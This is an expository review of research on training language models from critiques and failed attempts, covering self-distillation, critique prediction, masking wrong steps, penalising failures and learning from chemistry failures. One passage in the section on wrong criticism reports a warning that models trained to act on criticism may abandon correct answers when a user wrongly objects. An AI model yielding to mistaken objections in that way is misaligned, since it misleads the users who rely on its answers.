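Users want a good answer the first time, before a critic has read it. If a model only learns to respond well to criticism, its first answers may not improve. Song and colleagues developed two methods to address this problem and compared them with training on rewards alone. The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic was Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters.

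Their first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give at once the answer it reached after criticism. With the $80 problem, it would work like this:

1. The model answers $80.
2. The critic replies that the 25% cut applies to the new price of $100.
3. The model sees its old solution and the critique, and writes a new solution that ends in $75.
4. Training makes the new solution more likely as a response to the original problem, without the critique.

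In step 3, the prompt tells the model not to mention the critique or the earlier attempt, so that the new solution makes sense by itself. The update in step 4 increases

A × log(policy's probability of the new solution, given only the problem)

The advantage, A, is the revision's score minus the average score of the first attempts. Suppose eight first attempts all fail and all eight revisions succeed. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from either group, but Song and colleagues' method gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1. If half the first attempts had been right, the advantage would be 0.5, so the training signal weakens as the model solves more problems without the critic.

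In theory, the update should also correct for the model having seen the critique when it wrote the revision. The correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it. For long texts this ratio becomes extreme. If each of 200 tokens is 10% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and worked better without the correction, although omitting it makes the update slightly biased.

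Their second method trains the model to predict the critique. It adds this loss to the usual reinforcement learning:

loss = −sum over the critique's tokens of log(policy's probability of the token, given the problem and the attempt)

To predict a critique such as "the cut applies to the new price", the model has to represent what went wrong in the solution. It uses the same parameters to solve problems, so learning to predict critiques may also improve its solutions, even though the method doesn't directly teach it corrected answers. The model can also learn from every critique, even when all attempts fail.

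The table shows how well the models did on their first attempt, without a critic. The column "Rewards, with critic" is for a model that saw critiques and revised its answers during training, but learned from the rewards in the ordinary way.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards, with critic | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
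| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, first training set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, second training set | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench stories (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In Knights and Knaves, the solver has to work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. Both methods more than doubled the accuracy reached with rewards alone on this puzzle. Having a critic during training made no difference by itself on Knights and Knaves or Shortest Path, but it accounted for nearly all of the gain on Binary Matrix.

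The improvements on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, were only 2 to 8 percentage points. Song and colleagues point out that the test puzzles closely resembled the training puzzles, while the maths problems came from a different source. Starting accuracy may also matter. Llama already solved more than a third of the maths problems before training, so it could learn plenty from rewards, whereas it solved only about one in 20 of the Knights and Knaves puzzles.

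To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced them with a single sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did clearly worse with this sentence than with full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The researchers show this difference in graphs, without giving final figures. It rules out the possibility that the model only needed a second try.

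A model that has learned to predict critiques can also criticise its own answers after training. Letting it do so improved its accuracy further, but the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

### The learner as its own teacher

Self-distillation can also work without a rewritten answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model computes token probabilities for its own failed attempt twice, once with the feedback in its context and once without. Training moves the probabilities computed without the feedback towards those computed with it.

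Step 3 of the $80 solution is "The 25% cut is $20". Without feedback, the model might give "$20" a probability of 60%. With feedback that the cut applies to the new price, it might give it 5%. The log of the ratio, log(0.05/0.60), is about −2.5, so training strongly discourages that token. The feedback hardly changes the probabilities in steps 1 and 2, so training has little effect on them. A comment on the whole solution therefore provides a separate signal for every token, without anyone having to mark the wrong step.

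This method needed fewer attempts than GRPO to learn reasoning tasks. Its advantage grew with model size, and it could do worse than GRPO with weaker models. The reason is probably the same as for GPT-3's results with offensive words. The model acts as its own teacher here, so it can't learn from a comment it can't use.

The feedback can come from a program, such as the error message from code that crashed, or from users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies the method to users' replies to a chatbot. If a user writes "I meant the price after the rise", the model can identify which parts of its answer should have been different. If the user changes the subject, the message barely affects the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. This matters because developers can't expect users to label their replies as feedback.

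### Adding other failed attempts

One critique covers one attempt, but a model usually makes several attempts at each problem during training. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put all the failed attempts at a problem into one prompt, with a critique of each, and had the model write improved answers. If hardly any of the original attempts had succeeded, they replaced one failed attempt in the group with a successful revision, so that GRPO had a success to compare the failures with.

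They tested this on general chatbot tasks, with Qwen3-235B as both critic and judge. The scores below are averages over six measures.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| The same, with critiques of single attempts | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Critiques of single attempts added almost nothing. The benefit came from also showing the model its other failures, and from training it to revise answers as well as write them. Nearly half of Llama's gain over single-attempt critiques comes from one measure, a length-adjusted win rate, so the Qwen result may be more typical.

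Huang and colleagues also report that their method learned about 2.2 times as fast as training on scores alone. But they measure speed in training steps, and each step of their method includes a second group of answers, so the saving in computation is smaller.

### Changing the text instead of the model

Feedback can also improve a piece of text directly, without training. In Feedback Descent, a method from Stanford AI Lab, an evaluator comments on a candidate text, such as the written formula of a molecule. A language model then uses all the comments so far to write a better candidate. This loop can run for up to 1,000 rounds.

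In drug design, Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer simulated binding tests than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. Several of its molecules scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of 260,000 compounds. But the language model that edits the molecules was also trained on a lot of chemistry text, so the feedback may not fully explain these results.

The same method can improve the prompt a model receives. Song and colleagues tried this with Llama, which scored 8.25 on story writing, well above the 6.83 from training on rewards alone. On Knights and Knaves, it scored 5.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Better instructions can get a model to write in a style it can already produce, but they didn't give Llama a reasoning skill it lacked. Ye and Benton got a similar result with another method of rewriting prompts, which achieved none of the possible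 gain for stories and 25% for experiment plans.

NVIDIA used HelpSteer3's comments and edits to train one model to write feedback on an answer and another to revise the answer using that feedback. This improves the final answer but doesn't train the model that wrote the first draft.

### A diagnosis, or help from a stronger model?

Qwen3-235B can solve many problems that Llama 3.1 8B can't, so its critiques may work because they reveal parts of the solution. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of explaining errors. It would mostly confirm that small models learn from large ones, and developers already train small models on large models' answers for that reason.

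Song and colleagues did not include the correct answer in the critic's instructions. They asked it for the likely mistakes and "concrete, actionable hints" in under 200 words. In one published example, from Shortest Path, Llama had to find a way through a grid with obstacles and declared the puzzle impossible. The critic pointed out that Llama had overlooked a move, then listed every square on the way to the goal. Llama's second attempt followed that path exactly. In the terms used for the $80 problem, this critique contains a full repair as well as a diagnosis.

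Llama can't have succeeded by memorising such paths, because the tests used new puzzles. But the same critique recommended checking all four directions from every square, which is a general method for solving these puzzles. This leaves open whether the model needs an explanation of its own mistake or would learn as much from reading the critic's solutions.

The control with the one-sentence verdict doesn't resolve this question, because it removed both the diagnosis and the hints. Song and colleagues also didn't compare their methods with training on Qwen's own solutions to the same puzzles.

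The objection is weaker against Ye and Benton's comparison. Both of their judges learned from the same expert, and the training was meant to pass on that expert's judgment, so the expert's strength can't explain why critiques worked better than scores. The expert's strength does matter to whether people could take its place. Even Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points, and Ye and Benton acknowledge that real experts' preferences are more complicated.

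The best evidence against the objection comes from experiments where the critic only commented and the model did the rewriting. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, people marked the faults and Llama fixed them. In the 2022 summary experiment, InstructGPT rarely fixed the faults that the researchers had noticed until it received their comments. Error messages are also good evidence, because the program that produces them can't solve the task. In each case, the comments or error messages gave the model information about its answer that it lacked.

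However, the experiments with human critics involved summaries, questions about documents and general chatbot answers. The gains of 40 or 50 percentage points came from logic puzzles, where a much larger model wrote the critiques. None of these experiments trained a model on people's written criticism of its reasoning on hard problems.

The difference matters most for the strongest models, which have no stronger model to criticise them. Tayal and colleagues report that models correct themselves poorly when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, as it usually does when a model criticises its own work. If a model makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge, more self-criticism won't supply that knowledge. The results of *Beyond Corrected Actions* suggest that seeing the answers can partly make up for a critic being no stronger than the model it criticises, but unsolved problems have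 no known answers.

### Wrong and invented criticism

A critic can report an error that isn't there. For example, it might tell the solver of the $80 problem that step 1 is wrong and that 25% of $80 is $25. The damage depends on how the critique is then used.

Song and colleagues' self-distillation offers some protection against false criticism because a program checks the revised answer. If the criticism leads to another wrong answer, training doesn't reinforce it. Huang and colleagues likewise add only successful revisions to a group. On tasks without an answer key, this protection depends on how accurate the judge is.

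Training a model to predict critiques does not filter out false ones, so the model learns to reproduce them as readily as accurate ones and may repeat them when it later reviews its own work. Song and colleagues expect that feedback from real users will need filtering because it can be noisy or subjective.

The early method of fine-tuning on revisions also lacks protection against mistaken comments. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had a language model choose the revision that best followed the annotator's comment, so a revision that followed a mistaken comment would score well. The choice was unreliable even when the comments were sound. The model's pick was better than a random revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision would have been better 65% of the time.

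Tayal and colleagues warn that models that learn to act on criticism may start to accept it whether or not it is right, so a user who wrongly objects to a correct answer could persuade the model to abandon it. They expect producing feedback to become easy and checking it to be the harder task.

Critics can disagree without either being wrong. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators hardly ever highlighted exactly the same passages, but nobody had asked them to find every fault, and they might well have accepted each other's points. Such differences do make false criticism harder to detect. If two people choose different answers, a developer can see the conflict and ask a third person. But a person who leaves a sentence unmarked when someone else criticises it may have overlooked the fault or may have thought the sentence was fine.

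Feedback from chatbot users is the hardest to check. A message on another subject does little harm, because it barely changes the model's probabilities. But if a user insists that the correct answer of $75 should be $80, the complaint may change those probabilities substantially, and training would then make the correct solution less likely.

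## Can a model train on failed attempts without copying them, and does it then do better on new problems?

A model can learn from failed attempts without copying their mistakes if training treats the wrong steps differently from the rest. Methods that do this usually improve results on new problems of the same kind, often by a few percentage points. Results on other kinds of problems are mixed. The largest gains on those problems came from training models simply to imitate failed attempts, but the variety of the training text may have contributed more to those gains than the failures did.

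### What imitation teaches

Fine-tuning on an attempt makes all its tokens more likely. A model trained on the $80 solution learns to calculate the price rise correctly, as in steps 1 and 2, but also learns the mistake in step 3, taking the cut from the old price. The next-token loss treats failed and successful attempts the same way. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, reject plain fine-tuning on failures because it would encourage more errors. Developers normally fine-tune on successful attempts and discard the others.

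Discarding failed attempts wastes a lot of text, much of which contains no mistakes. In SWE-smith, a public collection of about 25,000 attempts by an AI agent to fix software bugs, 61% of the attempts failed. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) checked 20 of these failures by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. The other steps were useful or harmless, such as reading the relevant files.

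JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* describes experiments showing that a model learns both skill and mistakes from the attempts it imitates. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, on only 5,000 failed attempts by a stronger model raised the share of bugs it fixed on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 27.7%. The article attributes this gain to the stronger model's ability, since even its failed attempts show how to explore a codebase and use the tools. But a model trained on those failures plus 5,000 successes did worse than one trained on the successes alone.

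### Hiding the wrong steps

Slinko and colleagues' solution is to leave the mistakes in the text but remove them from the loss. A critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, read each failed attempt and labelled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then minimised

loss = −sum over steps of w × log(model's probability of the step)

where w is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. With the $80 solution, training would skip step 3 but still use steps 1 and 2. The model reads the harmful step as part of the context for later steps. If the solver had noticed the error afterwards and gone back to the $100 price, the model would learn to make that correction without learning to make the error.

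| Attempts used in training | Bugs fixed | Fixed at least once in seven tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 failures | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps hidden | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, harmful steps hidden in the failures | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| The same, harmful steps hidden in both | 29.4% | 41.2% |

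The third and fifth rows use the same attempts, so hiding the harmful steps accounts for the 3.7-point difference. The evidence that failures add something to successes is weaker. The best model beat the one trained on successes by only 1.3 points, and it trained on twice as many attempts. SWE-smith contains nearly 10,000 successes, enough to test whether 5,000 more would have helped as much. Retraining a model with a different random seed also changed its score by 1.1 points on average. When the models had seven tries at each bug, the failures made no difference.

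The critic was unreliable. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. These false alarms may explain why hiding steps in successful attempts did damage, since some of the hidden steps probably helped.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) does without a critic by hiding any step that produced an error message, such as a command with invalid arguments, but it keeps steps where the agent triggers an error on purpose while reproducing a bug or running tests. This rule improved performance by more than 2 points. It is easy to apply, but it misses every mistake that doesn't produce an error message.

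### Tagging failures and keeping corrections

Another approach is to tell the model which attempts failed. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier methods that put a marker or prefix on each attempt, much as Chain of Hindsight did with "Good:" and "Bad:". But like a good-or-bad label, a tag on a whole failed attempt marks its correct steps as bad too.

A more informative record keeps the mistake next to its correction. In the LeMa method (2023), GPT-4 finds the wrong step in a solution, explains it and corrects the solution, and a smaller model trains on the result. *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024) added such corrections to pretraining. Models trained on artificial school maths problems, with a correction immediately after each wrong step, became more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. In *Stream of Search* (2024),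 a model trained on entire searches for solutions to a number puzzle, including dead ends and backtracking, solved more puzzles than one trained only on the best path to each solution. Programs generated the mistakes in the last two experiments, so the data was much cleaner than a record of real mistakes.

Sina's *AI智能体会犯错，但没人认真记录过这5万次失败* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the Agent Error Dataset, in which researchers at the company Apodex collected more than 50,000 failures by AI agents during normal tasks in 33 environments. For each failure, a system tries to identify the wrong step, explain it and propose a different action, with evidence from the record. Of 11,116 diagnoses, only 57.4% passed the check on that evidence.

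The researchers then tested the proposed repairs by restoring the environment to the moment before the mistake and letting the agent continue twice, once with the new action and once, as a control, with the original. In 3,062 such pairs, the agent succeeded 51.1% of the time with the new action and 18.4% with the original. In 470 of the 1,564 cases where the first proposed repair worked, the original action also worked when retried, so bad luck had probably contributed to some of the original failures.

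From these records they built three kinds of training example:

- The situation before the mistake, followed by the right action
- The situation after the mistake, with the mistake still visible, followed by an action that corrects it
- The same, with a short reflection on what went wrong before the correction

The researchers compared each repair method with training on successes alone. In WebShop-lite, a simplified online shop, leaving the mistake visible to the model raised the success rate by 6.67 percentage points. In TextQuest, a text adventure, every repair method did worse than training on successes alone, by up to almost 10 points. Many of the new failures came from running out of steps, so the agents may have learned to spend too many steps on corrections.

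### Making wrong steps less likely

The methods so far still raise the probability of everything they don't hide. Training can also lower the probability of a failed attempt directly, as reinforcement learning does when it penalises one. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested rewards and penalties separately. They trained some models only on their own correct answers, each with a reward of +1, and others only on their own wrong answers, each with a reward of −1.

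A model computes the probability of each possible next token from a score called a logit. Suppose a failed attempt contains a token to which the model gave probability p. The penalty changes the logits in proportion to

−p × (1 − p) for that token, and +p × q for any other token with probability q

For example, the model might give the amount in step 3 of the $80 solution a 60% probability of being "$20", 30% of "$25" and 10% of "$15", and pick "$20". The logits then change by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. With a step size of one, the new probabilities are about 50%, 38% and 11%. The correct amount, "$25", gains most because it was already the most probable alternative, although the model wasn't given the answer.

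Rewarding a correct answer, by contrast, makes the alternatives less likely. If the model had picked "$25", the reward would lower the logits of all other tokens, including the first token of an equally good method, such as multiplying by 0.75. As a result, the model becomes more accurate, but its answers become less varied.

The formula also limits the harm to correct steps in a failed attempt. If the model gives a token in step 1 a probability of 99%, the push against that token is only about 0.01. But the formula also protects mistakes the model makes with the same confidence, so this method works best on errors the model is already unsure about.

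Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 problems from MATH and tested them on other maths problems. They measured how often a model got at least one right answer in a given number of tries, up to 256. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on a single try whether it learned from successes or failures. With more than eight tries, the version trained on successes did worse than the original model. The version trained on failures matched or beat the original model, even at 256 tries.

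The other model, Qwen3-4B, already solved 94.5% of MATH problems on the first try in its "thinking" mode, and the researchers trained it with this mode switched off. Learning only from failures brought it to 94.0%, about the same as ordinary GRPO at 93.9%, while learning only from successes didn't help. The result is impressive, though the model already had this ability in its thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalising failures refines a model's existing knowledge and does not introduce new behaviour.

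Setlur and colleagues used DPO to lower the probability of failures. As the number of problems grew, pairing any correct solution with any wrong one stopped helping, but pairs built around the first decisive mistake continued to help. They found that mistake by using continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, to identify the first step after which the model was unlikely to recover. In the $80 solution, this would be step 3. The rejected text ends at that step, so the comparison focuses on the mistake.

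Setlur and colleagues trained a model on comparisons between good and bad choices at the decisive step of a solution. It did as well as it would have if trained only on stronger models' correct solutions to eight times as many problems. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions gave the same gain as doubling the number of problems. However, training on large numbers of correct solutions could make a model worse, because some contained irrelevant or wrong steps that it learned to repeat. The comparisons helped it unlearn those steps.

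Some failures are more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a near miss provides a much stronger signal than a random wrong answer, and describes a model trained to write plausible wrong solutions. That evidence fits the formula above, since a wrong answer the model would never give leaves almost nothing to correct.

### Avoiding what failures have in common

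All these methods need either some successes or a model that already has a reasonable alternative. On the hardest problems, the model may have neither. *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* (Lee and Fanti, 2025) describes BaNEL, a method for models that almost never succeed and for tasks where each check is expensive, such as testing a drug.

BaNEL trains a second model to imitate the failures. Only this second model learns to fail, and its purpose is to recognise attempts that resemble earlier failures. The system rejects a new attempt if

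(original model's probability of the attempt) / (failure model's probability of the attempt) < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the original model gives two attempts the same probability, 1 in 1,000. The failure model gives the first 1 in 50 and the second 1 in 10,000. Dividing the original model's probability by the failure model's gives 0.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the system rejects the first and tries the second. The system then trains another failure model on the new failures, and each round rules out more possible attempts.

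Lee and Fanti tested this on a small model that had learned to add numbers. A second small model, the attacker, had to write addition questions that the first would get wrong, and it initially succeeded about 4 times in 10,000. Lee and Fanti allowed 7,500 checks of whether a question worked, and they removed every success from the training data. Their method, BaNEL, still raised the success rate 278-fold on average, to roughly 11%. The attacker had learned to exploit the first model's trouble with numbers that begin with a zero and with sums that need a lot of carrying. Lee and Fanti then wrote simple rules based on these patterns, and questions that followed the rules succeeded almost every time.

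This task is a favourable test for BaNEL because the failures share a simple pattern. BaNEL also improved a model with 0.5 billion parameters on most of a set of hard GSM8K questions. It needs much more computation than simpler ways of encouraging new attempts, and it did no better than those methods when its failure model was poorly trained. It may also reject a correct attempt that looks like the failures. This could be a serious problem in mathematics, where many good proofs differ from bad ones in a single line.

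### Choosing what to practise next

A diagnosed failure can also guide the choice of new problems, so the failed attempt never becomes text for the model to imitate. After the $80 mistake, a useful next problem might be to find the final price when $200 rises by 50% and then falls by 50%. The same misunderstanding gives $200 instead of $150, which is an easier error to notice.

In *DIAG*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) have a stronger teacher model write such problems for a student model. In their example, the student estimates a probability without considering how common each possibility was beforehand. The teacher reads the faulty reasoning and writes a new question in which one possibility is extremely rare. The student tries each new problem several times, and its correct and incorrect solutions form pairs for DPO. The teacher works only from problems that the student has solved at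 least once, because those are probably within its reach. Chen and colleagues report that this method improves reasoning more than other ways of choosing problems do at an equal training budget.

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, describe DiagEvo, in which one model writes problems and another learns to solve them. A third model compares a failed solution with a successful one, finds the first point where the reasoning differs, and records the cause in general terms, without the numbers of the particular problem. The system counts how often each cause recurs and chooses between free exploration and targeted practice with this formula:

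chance of a freely chosen problem = 1 / (1 + z / k)

Here z is the current number of failures from unresolved causes, divided by the number in the first round, and k is a constant. A cause counts as resolved once the solver answers related problems consistently. If k is 1 and the number of failures hasn't changed, half the new problems target known weaknesses. When failures fall to a quarter of their original number, the share drops to 20%.

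With Qwen3-8B as the solver, DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five maths tests, compared with 63.4% before training and 67.8% for R-Zero, a similar method that doesn't diagnose errors. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnosing model with a 235-billion-parameter one raised the average by only one point, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a very large model. However, even the smaller diagnosing model had been through post-training, while the solver was a base model.

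DiagEvo has no answer key, so it counts an answer as a failure if it differs from the solver's most common answer. This means it can diagnose a correct solution as a mistake. It reduces this risk by discarding problems where the two most common answers have similar numbers of votes.

### New problems of the same kind

These results are hard to compare because each experiment controlled for different things. The table covers tests on tasks like those used in training.

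| Study | Compared with | Kept equal | Still different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues | Successes only | Model and type of task | Twice as many attempts with failures |
| Slinko and colleagues | The same attempts with mistakes visible | Number of attempts | Only the hidden steps |
| Setlur and colleagues | Correct solutions only | Source of the problems | Extra computation to find the decisive mistakes |
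| Zhu and colleagues | Successes only, and GRPO | Problems and attempts per problem | Number of attempts that updated the model |
| Lee and Fanti | Other ways of encouraging new attempts | Limit on the number of checks | More computation for BaNEL |
| Wei and colleagues | Other systems that write their own problems | Starting model | A separate diagnosing model |

The comparison in the second row comes closest to isolating what a failure record adds to a failed attempt, and it suggests that knowing which steps were wrong helps. Zhu and colleagues provide the most informative comparison between learning from failures and learning from successes. Both versions started from the same model and problems, and the one that learned from failures kept a variety of correct answers that the other lost. None of the comparisons kept all other conditions, including computation, equal.

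A model trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones may do better only because it had more training data. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered reasoning traces did better on competition maths than one trained on only the 421 of them that ended in a correct answer. The lengths of the unfiltered traces also varied over four times as widely, because filtering had removed long attempts at difficult problems. The gain could have come from the extra traces, the wider range of lengths or the harder problems.

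### Other kinds of problem

Tian and colleagues ran the most extensive out-of-distribution tests. They collected Qwen3-8B's solutions to maths problems, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and fine-tuned five models to imitate about 3,600 solutions of either kind, with no tags or hidden steps. The general tests below combine MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which contain multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

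| Model | Maths, after successes | Maths, after failures | General tests, after successes | General tests, after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

On maths, neither kind was consistently better. Training on failures gave scores 10 to 15 points higher on the general tests with every model, and an average of 4 points higher on tests of planning and medical knowledge. Training on both kinds together worked about as well on the general tests as training on failures alone.

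In the reverse experiment, the models trained on MMLU questions and took maths tests. Failures raised the three smallest models' scores by 3 to 4 points, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 1 point, and made no difference at 32 billion parameters. The benefit may therefore depend on the training subject or shrink as models grow.

Tian and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety in failed attempts, which go wrong in many ways but still contain good reasoning. Correct solutions tend to follow similar paths, so a model can fit them quickly by learning a few shortcuts. Models trained on failures used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often, and spread their probabilities over more possible continuations.

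To exploit this, the researchers developed a method that trains on everything but gives more weight to examples the model is learning slowly. If an example's loss fell by d since the last pass through the data, its weight becomes

α × (1 − sigmoid(β × d))

where α and β are constants. With β at 12, an example whose loss fell by 0.1 gets less than half the weight of one whose loss didn't change. Early in training this favours failures. Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 2.5 points on maths and 1.7 on the general tests.

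Some of the main effect may come from how models present their answers. Before training, Llama scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10%, so it must have failed to give most answers in the expected form. For most of the models, training on failures had its biggest advantage on this test. The advantage on the other two tests is still about 5 to 15 points, though those tests may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

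The "failures" may also include correct solutions. When a language model sorted the maths failures by type of error, it put 71% of them in a category called "Evaluation System". If that means the answer checker was at fault, most of the supposed failures contained sound reasoning. Tian and colleagues matched the number of solutions but don't describe matching the problems. Models fail more often on hard problems, and training on those might help whether or not the solutions are right.

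In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested whether successes would work just as well. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions gave a slightly lower score. Adding about 98,000 wrong solutions brought the score to 43.7, almost matching reinforcement learning.

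The researchers then replaced about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones, and the score was practically the same, at 43.4. In this experiment, a wrong solution helped about as much as another correct one. Failures are therefore a convenient source of extra data, since developers have already paid to generate them, but the result gives no evidence that the model learns anything from mistakes that it wouldn't learn from correct solutions. The researchers replaced only about a tenth of the wrong solutions, so replacing all of them might still make a difference.

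Hou and colleagues also found evidence in favour of variety. They had a language model label the method in each solution, and the number of methods that appeared regularly rose from 101 with one solution per problem to 132 with eight. Rare methods helped on the general tests. But dropping problems the model had never solved during reinforcement learning improved its general reasoning, which suggests harder material isn't always better. The answer format may be an issue here too, because one of their fine-tuned models did well on maths but scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro.

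Who wrote a solution can matter more than whether it is correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's wrong solutions worked better than fine-tuning on correct ones written by people. It suggests this is because text from a model, especially one in the same family, is closer to what the model being trained would write. This could make model-written failures look valuable whenever the alternative is human writing, for a reason unrelated to failure.

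Models can benefit from training on reasoning without using its content. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes training models on question-answering examples that paired wrong intermediate steps with right final answers. Their final answers were at least about as accurate as those of models trained on correct steps, although their own intermediate steps were worse. They had apparently learned the form of the reasoning from the wrong steps, and learned to answer correctly from the right final answers.

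Imitation can fail badly when the final answers are wrong as well. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions and then answered questions that test for social bias. It scored between 70% and 94%, depending on the category, after training on correct reasoning, and between 11% and 16% after training on incorrect reasoning. Training on both gave results in between. One possible reason for the contrast with Tian and colleagues is that a failed maths solution may contain thousands of sound tokens before the mistake, while the mistake can make up most of a short answer about a passage.

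The Agent Error Dataset gives little reason to expect that training on diagnosed failures transfers more reliably to new problems. After training on diagnoses from 1,656 tasks, Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference diagnosis about which step was wrong 63.6% of the time, up from 47.2%. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model, agreed 50.7% of the time. But many test cases came from the same environments as the training cases. On one independent test set, accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 33–35%. On another, it fell in two of three training runs. When the researchers removed tasks that overlapped with the training data, the remaining gain was small enough to be due to chance.

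Training agents to act on the repairs transferred even less well. Sina reports that agents trained to take the right action before the mistake scored lower than agents with no extra training in the full versions of two simulated environments, by 5.2 points in ALFWorld and 9.3 in ScienceWorld. The researchers couldn't establish why.

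## What has been learned from training on people's own failed attempts?

Training on people's failed attempts has improved models in chemistry, programming and robotics, though the gains were mostly modest. None of the main experiments compared failure records with preference labels. The main difficulty is that people and models make different mistakes, so a record of a person's mistake may teach the model to avoid an error it doesn't make.

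### Failed reactions

Chemistry is a good field for learning from other people's failures because a reaction that doesn't work is evidence about the chemicals, no matter who ran it.

In an early example, Norquist, Friedler and Schrier of Haverford College and their colleagues built a program to predict whether a set of ingredients would form a crystal. According to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016), they used nearly 4,000 experiments, including failures they had to transcribe from old, unpublished laboratory notes. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the reactions the program recommended worked, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. The program did equally well whether or not the new ingredients resembled familiar ones.

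A program that predicts success or failure needs examples of both, so the failures were essential here. But the comparison with chemists doesn't show how much each failed experiment added.

Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, used failed reactions to train a language model that predicts a reaction's product from its ingredients, both written as text. The model had already been trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents, which mostly record successes. The researchers then trained it on a narrow family of reactions in which an atom such as bromine attaches to a ring of other atoms. The hard part is predicting where on the ring the atom attaches.

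The researchers compared fine-tuning on only successful reactions with reinforcement learning in which a classifier trained on both successes and failures judged the model's predictions. They adapted the second method from RLHF, using the classifier as the reward model. The table shows how often each model predicted the right product.

| Successes available | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning, with 748 failures as well |
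|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning did not improve the model, while reinforcement learning with the failures gained 3.6 percentage points, or about six of the 164 test reactions. With 220 successes, fine-tuning was clearly better. Graziani, one of the researchers, says in IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* that reinforcement learning with failures is suited to experiments with many failures and very few successes.

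Failures also helped much less than successes. Adding 198 successes raised the accuracy of fine-tuning by 13.6 points, nearly four times the gain from 748 failures. This may be because a failure carries less information. In one of the paper's examples, one of six candidate products is right. If all six seem equally likely, a success identifies the right one and carries log₂(6) ≈ 2.6 bits, while a failure rules out only one and carries log₂(6/5) ≈ 0.26 bits. The two methods also learn in different ways, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

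A bigger problem with using this result as evidence about people's failures is that nobody had run the 748 failed reactions. The researchers generated them by moving the atom to a wrong position in the product. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a review, suggests that models trained on generated failures could pick out reactions that are likely to fail, and that automated equipment could then run them to produce real records.

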